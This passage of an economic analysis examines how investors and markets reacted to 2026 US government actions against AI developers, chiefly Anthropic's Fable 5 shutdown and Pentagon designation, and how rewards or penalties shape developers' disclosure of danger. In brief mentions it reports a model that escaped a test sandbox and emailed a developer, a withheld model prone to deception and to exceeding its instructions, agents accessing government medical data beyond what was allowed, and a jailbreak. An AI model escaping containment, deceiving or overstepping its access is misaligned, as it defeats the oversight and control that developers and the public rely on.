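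These numbers are one forecaster's judgement, and no investor had to back them with money. But they give the typical outcome and the worst one separately, which a contract price cannot do. The SpaceX adjustment also shows why a simple before-and-after comparison would have been wrong.

### Was the ban good advertising?

Arbisoft and Parfenov raised the idea that the order could promote Fable 5, and it spread beyond marketing blogs. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the economist Ara Kharazian called Fable 5 a model "so good its release was briefly blocked by the U.S. government". Ramp issues payment cards to businesses and uses their spending to track which AI companies they pay.

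The best evidence for the claim is that Anthropic gained customers after the shutdown. In July, 43.5% of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid for its products, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. OpenAI's share rose by only 0.23 points, to 39.7%. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, from Slash, another card company, shows a much bigger change, with Anthropic's share of Slash customers' AI spending rising from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July.

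Ramp's figures from before July give weaker support to the claim that publicity from the order helped Anthropic. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which introduced its June index, is dated 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and three days before the order. The order therefore cannot explain any lead Anthropic had in that index. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, published in mid-July, found that demand for cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying Anthropic. That is evidence against a large loss of customers, but it does not show that Anthropic gained from the publicity.

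The July increase came after the order, but other things also changed that month. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and on 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, a cheaper model that soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. Kharazian also wrote that growth in Anthropic's adoption had slowed in recent months, the opposite of what a successful advertisement would produce.

Slash's figures look like a dip followed by a recovery. Its index of total AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Multiplying the index by Anthropic's share gives about 226 for the company in June and 672 in July, and a change in reputation is unlikely to have tripled spending in one month. Slash warns that occasional large charges affect its monthly totals, and a single customer accounted for about 80% of July spending on one smaller AI company. Anthropic's best model was also unavailable for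 more than half of June, so measuring from that month exaggerates any growth that followed.

Most businesses did not buy Fable 5, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that the government's order advertised it. In the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there. OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. According to Ramp's July figures, as the software developer Simon Willison lists them, businesses spent more on the older Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which the order did not cover. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable 5 still accounted for only 11% of corporate spending on Anthropic two months after its release.

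Price is probably the main reason for Fable 5's low sales. It cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kharazian concluded that businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the price. The order may also have made the product slightly worse, because the filter that Anthropic added to satisfy the government blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Sales might have been even lower without the publicity, but any benefit was too small to overcome the price, so it could not have made up for much lost revenue.

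*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August article, reports that the company's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. That pattern is consistent with the company losing sales until the model returned.

Investors had little to learn from the order about the model's ability. Before the order, Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on a widely used test of fixing software problems and 80.3% on a harder version, and Anthropic had spent the spring offering an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners. The contract on Hyperliquid had also risen above $1,800 on the launch. In the second section's example, a restriction adds only about 3% to the value of a developer that investors are already 90% sure is the leader, and even that gain depends on the government having acted because of the model's strength.

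The card data come mainly from American businesses and leave out consumers, so they could have missed a benefit. They could also have missed losses among foreign customers, whom the order was meant to exclude and who had the most reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not cut off.

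## Other government actions against AI developers and the longer financial record

Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $1.75 trillion in November. In between, the US government acted against the company twice, first with the Defense Department's supply-chain-risk label and then with the June order. Anthropic's contracts, revenue and filings over the same months are better evidence than the valuations of whether government hostility helped the company.

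### A label for refusing the Pentagon's terms

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either use.

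According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February to accept the new terms within three days or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also mentioned the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

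Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The department's formal letter of 4 March was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

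The designation is an imperfect test of how investors treat a dangerous model. Although it resembles a safety intervention, the government was punishing Anthropic for limiting Claude's use and publicly defending those limits. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 27 August the judge ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Investors could therefore learn a good deal from the designation about Anthropic's relations with the administration, but almost nothing about what its models could do.

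Some official remarks were closer to praise. Hegseth spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. The Pentagon's March statement, quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), called the model a "critical capability". Trump gave the military six months to phase it out. Investors could have taken these as signs that Claude was hard to replace, though its usefulness was hardly news, since the military had been using it for well over a year.

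The measures were also in full force for only 27 days, because the judge suspended them on 26 March. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in a related case in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. The full court had not yet decided by the day after Anthropic's shares began trading (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), so investors have never known whether the designation would last.

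### The losses that executives swore to

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and three of its executives described the damage in sworn statements. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers responded to the government's announcements by dropping Claude only from their Defense Department work. If customers instead feared losing federal contracts over any dealings with Anthropic, he estimated that the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and several billion dollars overall.

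The specific deals come mostly from Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, and the estimate for military contracts from Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public-sector sales. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists them:

| Customer | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million in expected sales |
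| Several financial institutions | Negotiations disrupted | About $180 million |
| One customer | Paused its contract | $15 million |
| A financial technology company | Halved its contract | From $10 million to $5 million |
| The Defense Department | Expected to end existing and planned contracts | More than $150 million a year |

These add up to about $450 million, a little over 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate at the time, which was nearly $20 billion. Much of the $450 million had not yet been lost, because the financial institutions might still have signed and the customer that paused might have resumed. More than 100 business customers also contacted the company with worries about being associated with it, but not all of them would necessarily have left.

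The executives had a reason to describe the worst case, since they were asking a judge to suspend the measures before trial and had to show that waiting would cause lasting harm. Four days earlier, Amodei had publicly assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both could be true, because a narrow legal order can frighten customers it does not cover. The government did not dispute that defence contractors had started to review their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it.

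Customers left because they feared the government, not because they had lost trust in the product. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look to other providers. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. In the blacklist studies, US suppliers similarly dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. If a regulator called a developer's model unsafe, the developer would probably lose a different group of customers, and the Pentagon case gives little basis for estimating how many.

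Rao's most serious warning was that Anthropic could lose access to capital. The company had taken in a little over $5 billion of revenue since it began selling products, and had raised more than $60 billion from investors to pay for computing power. In the declaration, which The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces at length, Rao warned that losing customers could drive away investors, that trouble raising money could drive away more customers, and that Anthropic could then be unable to train its next models. One major investor had told Rao that the department was contacting the investor's portfolio companies to ask about their use of Claude.

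The spiral did not happen. Within three months, investors had put new money into Anthropic at more than twice its February valuation. But the judge's suspension came early enough that the new investment does not prove the fear was groundless.

Competitors gained immediately, as they did when other restricted products became unavailable. Within hours of the February announcements, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. By mid-June, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune.

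### A surge of sympathy

Consumers, by contrast, signed up for Claude in large numbers. On 28 February, the day after the announcements, the Claude app reached the top of Apple's chart of free US apps, ahead of ChatGPT. The following week, more than a million people signed up each day, and Claude became the most popular AI app in more than 20 countries.

O'Brien and Toropin attribute the rush of new users to people who sided with Anthropic's moral stance. These users were more like the readers who borrowed banned books than like investors who learn that a model is powerful. Many of them disagreed with the officials and could show it by downloading a free app. A developer whose model is restricted by the government for being good at finding software flaws doesn't give the public a similar principle to support.

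The new users also brought in little money at first. Companies accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's business as of January, according to Booth in *How Anthropic’s AI business risk could become existential*. Booth reports that run-rate revenue was nearing $20 billion in early March, up from about $14 billion weeks before, and other accounts put the March figure at about $19 billion. The new figure appeared within about a week of the designation. That was far too soon for the dispute to have added more than $5 billion a year in sales, most of them to businesses, though the rise is sometimes attributed to the app's success. Run-rate revenue had already risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and much of the growth came from Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

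### A request to OpenAI and a block in Italy

In June 2026 the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A delay should directly cost a developer far less than a shutdown. The request may have delayed some sales, but it did not prevent the model from becoming popular. GPT-5.6 Sol sold well among Ramp's business customers in July.

Investors' reaction to the request can't be separated from their reaction to the order against Anthropic, which came in the same month. OpenAI had no listed shares, and the main public signal, the odds that it would go public by the end of the year, fell during June. The request may have contributed, but so may the order, which showed OpenAI's investors what a harsher intervention would look like. The comparison could also have reassured them, since a request to slow down was much milder than an order that shut a product down.

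In an earlier case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in late March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority's main concerns were privacy and the lack of age checks, so the block was not evidence that ChatGPT was unusually capable.

Economists used the Italian block to measure AI's value to its users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did worse during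 the block than shares in less exposed ones.

These results concern OpenAI's customers, but they suggest that a developer can keep much of its demand through a short local block, because users who depend on a product look for ways to keep using it. That would have been harder in June 2026, when Anthropic itself switched the models off everywhere.

### From $380 billion to $1.75 trillion

Anthropic's value rose between every two dates on which investors set a price for the whole company. Its sales rose too, so the ratio of value to annual revenue is more informative than the value alone:

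| 2026 | Value | Annualised revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February funding round | $380 billion | About $14 billion | 27 |
| May funding round | $965 billion | About $47 billion | 21 |
| First day of trading, 19 November | About $1,750 billion | About $67 billion | 26 |

The May revenue figure comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The November figure is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Neither is an audited annual figure. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Anthropic seems to count some sales through cloud companies in full, while its peers count only their own share. This inflates the revenue column but should matter less for changes over time.

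Between February and May, the period that includes the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic's valuation grew 2.5 times and its revenue 3.4 times. The revenue growth is enough to explain the higher valuation. Investors were paying less per dollar of revenue after the designation than before it, but this doesn't show that the designation did harm, since investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows.

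Most of the rise in the ratio from 21 in May to 26 in November probably comes from how the table measures revenue, rather than from any reward for the June order. Third-quarter revenue reflects the company around mid-August, three months before the flotation. If sales grew by 27% over those three months, the ratio based on November sales would be the same as in May. Sales had grown by 45% in the previous quarter. The new value also includes cash, because Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in the flotation and $26 billion in a private share sale alongside it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

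Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day 17% higher, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). As with SenseTime, the first-day gain went to the investors who had bought the shares, and it does not show how much the company would have been worth without the government's actions.

### Why the comparison with OpenAI does not settle it

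One way to estimate what would have happened without government action is to look at a similar company that the government left alone. OpenAI seems to fit over the winter. Its valuation rose from $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale to $852 billion in March 2026, so a developer could gain 70% in five months without any restriction. WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* compares the $852 billion with Anthropic's $965 billion. It also reports that shares in chipmakers and other AI suppliers had been soaring, so much of the rise was common to the industry.

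Anthropic still grew faster than OpenAI, but OpenAI is a poor benchmark for the effect of the government's actions. OpenAI took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic lost, so the designation hurt Anthropic and helped OpenAI. In June, the administration intervened with both companies, using a shutdown for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI. Comparing the two would therefore measure the difference between a shutdown and a request, and would also include OpenAI's gains from Anthropic's troubles.

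The third quarter is a better test of whether the June order worked as advertising, because it began on the day Fable 5 returned and any lasting benefit from the publicity should have shown up in it. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when the revenue figure came out. The suggested causes are disappointment with several Opus models, problems over how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, a strong new model from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. Since the order is not among them, the weak quarter is not evidence that the order hurt Anthropic either.

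Even with a perfect benchmark, an effect of the size that the June contract prices suggested would be hard to detect. Anthropic's value grew by about 30% a month from February to May, so less than a week of growth at that rate would offset a 4% loss. An intervention could cost the company tens of billions of dollars without a detectable effect in a series of only three data points.

Capability news is also unlikely to explain the rise, because the company's quality was not much in doubt. On 9 June, three days before the order, PitchBook, which researches private companies, published *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note under the line "Quality confirmed. Price pending." Investors were still unsure whether future profits could justify a $965 billion valuation, and a restriction gives little evidence about that.

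### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus listed both government actions among its risks, according to a Reuters report published by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters saw the prospectus before its release. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February measures, and warned that actions similar to the June export controls could happen again. It said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome.

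Anthropic published the document on 26 October. Nolan reports that it also listed customers who might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, because of the Pentagon dispute. The cost of that protection would not appear in revenue, but a right to leave if the government intervenes makes a contract less valuable even if the customer never uses it.

In the filing, Anthropic also wrote that its positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" and enforcement that similar rivals might not face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It listed open disputes including the court case over the designation, the possible return of export controls and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It did not promise investors that it would stop speaking out. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic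 was willing to slow development of the most capable models only together with the rest of the industry.

These warnings are weak evidence about the size of any loss. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk but can seldom sue it for listing too many, so lawyers have good reason to list many. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

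The wording about revenue is more informative, because eight months after the designation Anthropic was still writing that it "may" lose material revenue. A company that had already lost billions could not safely describe the loss to investors as a mere possibility, so the worst of Rao's estimates had probably not come true by October. The investors who read these passages still bought the whole offering. They evidently accepted the risk at $83 a share, but nobody knows what they would have paid without that risk.

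### Whether share prices reflect news about AI risk

There is more data on listed companies. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors demand compensation for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI's dangers. A risk is "priced" if the shares most exposed to it earn different average returns from those least exposed, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

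Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI and risk from 2016 to 2025 and used a statistical model to sort them into topics. Shen then matched the topics to categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. Four categories had enough coverage for a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. Shen estimated how strongly each company's share price moved with unexpected changes in each measure, and compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

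Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to differences in share returns. Shares that rose most when it rose earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that rose least, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. The result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of the main test.

The category's name is misleading, though. Shen found that on the days the measure peaked, the articles were mostly about policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and state laws, and safety commitments by technology companies. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign of clearer rules. On this reading, the sensitive shares do well when AI policy becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, and investors want extra return for accepting that risk.

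If this is right, investors before 2026 worried more about government action than about the dangers themselves. News about malicious use, the category closest to the official reason for the June order, earned no reliable premium. The finding supports treating fear of further restrictions as a real cost to many companies at once. It also suggests a strict but predictable rule might cost a developer less than an unpredictable order that ends after 19 days.

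The evidence is indirect. Shen interpreted the misinformation measure after seeing the results, and another reader of the same articles might describe them differently. The articles end in December 2025, before either action against Anthropic. The specialised developers were private in those years, so the shares studied are those of companies that use AI, supply it or build models alongside other businesses. Average returns over months also do not show how a share price would react to a single order.

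### Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company

Since 19 November, Anthropic has had a daily share price, the kind of data used in the event studies of drug makers and car companies. Two episodes since then relate to government action, but neither involved a government order.

In one case, the company's shares rose 11.4% around the time that its chief executive, Amodei, published a proposal for federal AI policy. If investors expected federal rules mainly to hurt the company, the proposal should have lowered the price. EconoTimes cautions that the timing does not show that the proposal caused the rise.

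The other began on 30 November with four papers on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies many newer encryption methods. Anthropic said that one of its internal research models had discovered the results. US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), then said that American companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On Thursday 3 December, Anthropic's shares closed at $119.68, up 7.1% from $111.78 the day before. The rise added roughly $140 billion to the company's value, more than twice what it had lost over the June contract.

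Other prices that day suggest investors took the findings seriously. By midday the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were each up about 17%, while Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was down 8.5%. Capability news should produce this pattern, with gains and losses depending on who benefits from the discovery. But most of the news was in the published papers and the companies' own disclosures. Officials added a reassurance, and relief could have raised Anthropic's shares.

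An event study of the 3 December rise is not yet possible because the shares had been trading for only ten days, too few to fit the market model. For a one-day gain of 7.1% to be statistically significant, the normal daily variation would have to be below 3.6%. Anthropic's is almost certainly higher. The shares fell from about $97 to below $83 within a week of the flotation (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*), then rose by more than a third by 2 December.

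In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The request is the closest thing since the flotation to an attempted restriction based on what a model can do, and it has had no visible effect on the share price so far. On Friday 4 December, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, almost the same as on Thursday. The companies replied on Saturday, when the exchanges were closed, so investors have not yet been able to trade on their answer. Their joint statement announced no pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

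## What developers would do if restriction were rewarded or punished

Investors and regulators both read the joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December. A regulator who learns that a company has found weaknesses in encryption may want to restrict the company, while an investor may want to buy its shares. What a developer admits, tests for and builds will depend partly on which effect it expects to be larger.

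### One statement, two audiences

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when such a claim is believable if two audiences hear it. In their model, the speaker knows the truth, and each audience acts on what it believes.

A speaker who tells the truth instead of lying gains v with one audience and w with the other. A private claim to the first audience is credible only if v is positive whatever the truth is. A public claim needs only v + w to be zero or more, so the effect on one audience can keep the speaker honest with the other.

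An AI developer's private claims about its model would be hard to believe, because it would always want investors to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. In public, it has to make the same claim to both. Farrell and Gibbons call this case mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a high credit rating from lenders and low wage demands from its union.

Suppose investors would add $12 billion to the value of a developer that truthfully claimed to have a dangerous and powerful model. They would add only $6 billion for a developer that made the same claim about an ordinary model, because customers would soon discover the truth. Regulators who believed the claim would restrict the model, which would cost either developer the same amount.

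| Cost of the restriction | Net gain from claiming danger, powerful model | Net gain from claiming danger, ordinary model | Who claims danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | +$8 billion | +$2 billion | Both developers |
| $9 billion | +$3 billion | −$3 billion | Only the one with the powerful model |
| $15 billion | −$3 billion | −$9 billion | Neither |

Developers are honest about danger only if the restriction costs between $6 billion and $12 billion. If it costs less, they all claim danger, so investors stop paying for the claim. If it costs more, they all claim to be harmless, and regulators learn nothing from what they say. Better public tests would widen this range. If tests showed that a model was ordinary so quickly that falsely claiming danger was worth only $1 billion, both developers would tell the truth under any restriction costing between $1 billion and $12 billion.

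*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) models a company whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. In many cases, strong and weak companies choose the same contract in every reasonable outcome, so neither investors nor the competitor learn anything from it. The equivalent in AI would be risk statements that all sound alike. The long list of dangers in Anthropic's prospectus may already be an example.

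### If restriction were rewarded

The easiest way to earn the reward would be to describe models as more dangerous than they are. Developers could keep doing this even if it fooled nobody. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains how this can happen with inflated earnings. In its model, managers give up good investments to make current profits look better. Investors expect this and adjust for it, so a manager who stopped would make the business look worse than it is. Similarly, if investors came to expect exaggerated warnings, a developer that described its model accurately would look weaker than its rivals.

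Outside testing is the main check on exaggeration, because a tester can show that a model lacks an ability its maker claimed. It works less well if the developer chooses the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. An official "dangerous" label would be such a certificate, since it would not show how far a model exceeded the limit.

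Evaluators can also face conflicts of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to the models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw from a case.

Exaggerating a model's danger at least does not make the model more dangerous. But a developer could also earn the reward by building or demonstrating a dangerous ability, and outside tests would only confirm it. The extra reward would change little for abilities that customers want, such as finding software flaws, because developers already have good reason to build them. It would matter more for abilities with few legitimate buyers, such as help with making weapons.

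Liability is a check that makes developers pay for the harm their models cause. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) calculated how much liability would make a single firm's best time to launch a risky AI system also the best time for society. Under their condition, the firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit. If a launch brings the firm $10 billion in profit and its customers another $20 billion in value, the firm gets a third of the benefit and should bear a third of any harm.

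Choi and colleagues' reasoning extends to capability news, which they do not consider. If the alarming launch also added $5 billion to the firm's value at its rivals' expense, the firm would gain $15 billion while society still gained $30 billion. The firm should then bear half the harm, so when investors reward danger, liability must be stricter to produce the same behaviour. This works only if the firm is worth enough to pay its share of the harm.

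A developer might also spend less on safeguards, hoping that a government would intervene. This is the least attractive strategy, because a restriction that follows a failed safeguard mainly reveals a defect. The June order, for example, cost Anthropic sales and left Fable 5 with a stricter filter.

If restriction were rewarded, developers would most want one too mild to affect most sales, such as an official label or a short delay. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 created one possibility, a voluntary 30-day review of highly capable models before release, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Models that meet certain benchmarks, which may be classified, become "covered frontier models". A developer could tell investors that its model had earned this label, and if the benchmarks were classified, investors could not check how much it meant.

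This strategy is limited because the developer does not control how far the government goes. The June shutdown came only ten days after the executive order.

### If restriction were punished

A developer that expects to lose money from a restriction has reason to understate danger, report it late, or avoid discovering it. Avoiding discovery is the hardest of these to detect because the developer has no findings to hide.

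Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a duty to disclose test results can stop a seller from testing. Suppose a model is worth 100 if tests show it is safe and 40 if they show it is dangerous, with equal odds. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent developer is hiding a bad result and value its model at close to 40, so the developer does better by testing and publishing.

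If the law requires developers to publish every result, buyers know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, and they value its model at the average of 70. A developer that tests would also get 70 on average but would have to pay for the tests, so it has no financial reason to test. An AI developer has to do some testing to know whether its model works, but it could skip the tests that matter only to regulators, such as tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons.

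Fines for concealment have a similar side effect. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that can run a trial and hide a bad result, and an agency that might catch it. Stricter enforcement made the firm hide less but also made it less willing to run the trial. One reason is that the public trusts a product more when inspectors have looked for hidden problems and found none, so a firm with no information looks better when inspection is strict. The best fine may therefore be below the maximum.

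Kim studied delay among drug companies between 2012 and 2017. Kim counted a firm as under short-term pressure if it was in the top quarter on a measure such as how often it only just met analysts' profit forecasts or how widely its shares were spread among investors. After reports of harm, these firms were 48% to 77.5% less likely to recall a drug than other firms selling the same drug. Patients and doctors also reported 10% to 48% more harmful events for these firms' products.

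The delay did not protect shareholders. Kim found that the fifth of firms that recalled slowest did worse than the fifth that recalled fastest, by 7.01 percentage points over the 30 days after the recall and 13.12 points over 60 days. Some of that gap may exist because slow recalls involved more serious problems. Chen and colleagues found that investors punished early recalls more, but they looked only at the days around the announcement. A manager worried about this week's share price may therefore delay even when it costs shareholders more in the end. Anthropic has faced this daily pressure only since its shares began trading in November.

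Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, suggests one reason for such delays. Its participants thought developers may have strong reasons to suppress information if the law does not protect those who disclose a risk before they can fix it.

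Companies that use AI seem to face the same problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Companies that disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal.

### Models that their makers withheld

Developers have sometimes restricted their own models and explained why. These cases are a partial test of whether they use danger as advertising.

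| Model and date | Stated reason for holding it back | Who could use it at first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI), February 2019 | Could mass-produce fake text | Everyone, but only a much smaller version | Full release in November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Very good at finding software flaws | Selected partners | Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, went on sale in June |
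| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Failed the company's own safety tests | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI kept the base model for later versions |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), September 2026 | Safeguards were not ready | US government and trusted security specialists | Opened to paying users in October |

GPT-2 is the best example of a warning that proved too strong. OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and by November 2019 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had been uncertain, not deliberately exaggerating. Microsoft still invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, but there is no evidence that the warning attracted the investment.

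Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview had more support. Forrest reports that in the company's own tests the model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Once, when testers asked it to try to escape from a secure environment, it escaped and emailed a developer about it. Anthropic gave the model to about 20 organisations, and later about 150, so that they could repair critical software.

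According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic's valuation rose sharply that spring, but its revenue growth is enough to explain the rise.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain as advertising because the reason was unflattering. The model was more prone than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Ray (2026) quotes the company's verdict in the title of *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer event, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI was trying to excite investors, but also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety.

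Gemini 4 Argon is the only one of the four models whose maker was publicly traded. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now. *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares were down 2% the next day, at $338.85, while a fund of large technology companies was up 1%. Moadel attributes part of the fall to the limited release, which left it unclear how much money the model would make.

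Alphabet's abnormal return was about −2.5%, measured against the Nasdaq 100, which was up 0.54%. If Alphabet's shares normally make unexplained moves of 1.5% a day, the t-value is only −1.7. Moadel's prices also come from the middle of the trading day. Google announced the model and the restriction together, so investors may have been disappointed with the model or its low introductory price.

Analysts at BNP Paribas were more positive. According to 智通财经's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)发布Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, they saw the model, which beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 13 of 19 benchmarks, as new proof that Google was committed to staying competitive at the frontier. But they left their target price for Alphabet at $420, so they did not think the news made the company more valuable. Google opened the model to paying users within weeks, so the restriction cost it little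 in sales.

None of these cases shows a clear financial reward for withholding a model. They also cannot show how common concealment is, because a developer that hid a danger or never looked for one would not appear in the table.

### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the June order?

David Sacks, who blamed Anthropic for the June shutdown, had complained about the company's warnings long before. In October 2025, he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Together, these complaints suggest that Anthropic invited the order, because describing a product as a potential weapon gives the government a reason to treat it as one.

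Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the order, makes a related criticism. Anthropic said in April that its model was too dangerous for general release, and in June that other public models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Mishcon de Reya argues that both claims may be partly true but cannot both be the whole truth. As the two-audience model predicts, Anthropic stressed the danger when explaining a launch and played it down when answering a regulator.

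But the claims do not contradict each other, because the April warning was about everything the model could do without safeguards, while the June reply was about what one narrow jailbreak had unlocked. The product Anthropic sold in June also differed from what it had withheld in April, because the older Opus 4.8 handled requests to Fable 5 that crossed a safety limit.

The better reply to Sacks is that others could check the warnings. Anthropic's partners ran Mythos Preview on their own software, and the UK AI Security Institute's public results confirmed that a Mythos model was good at cyberattack tasks, though they did not confirm that Anthropic was far ahead of every other developer.

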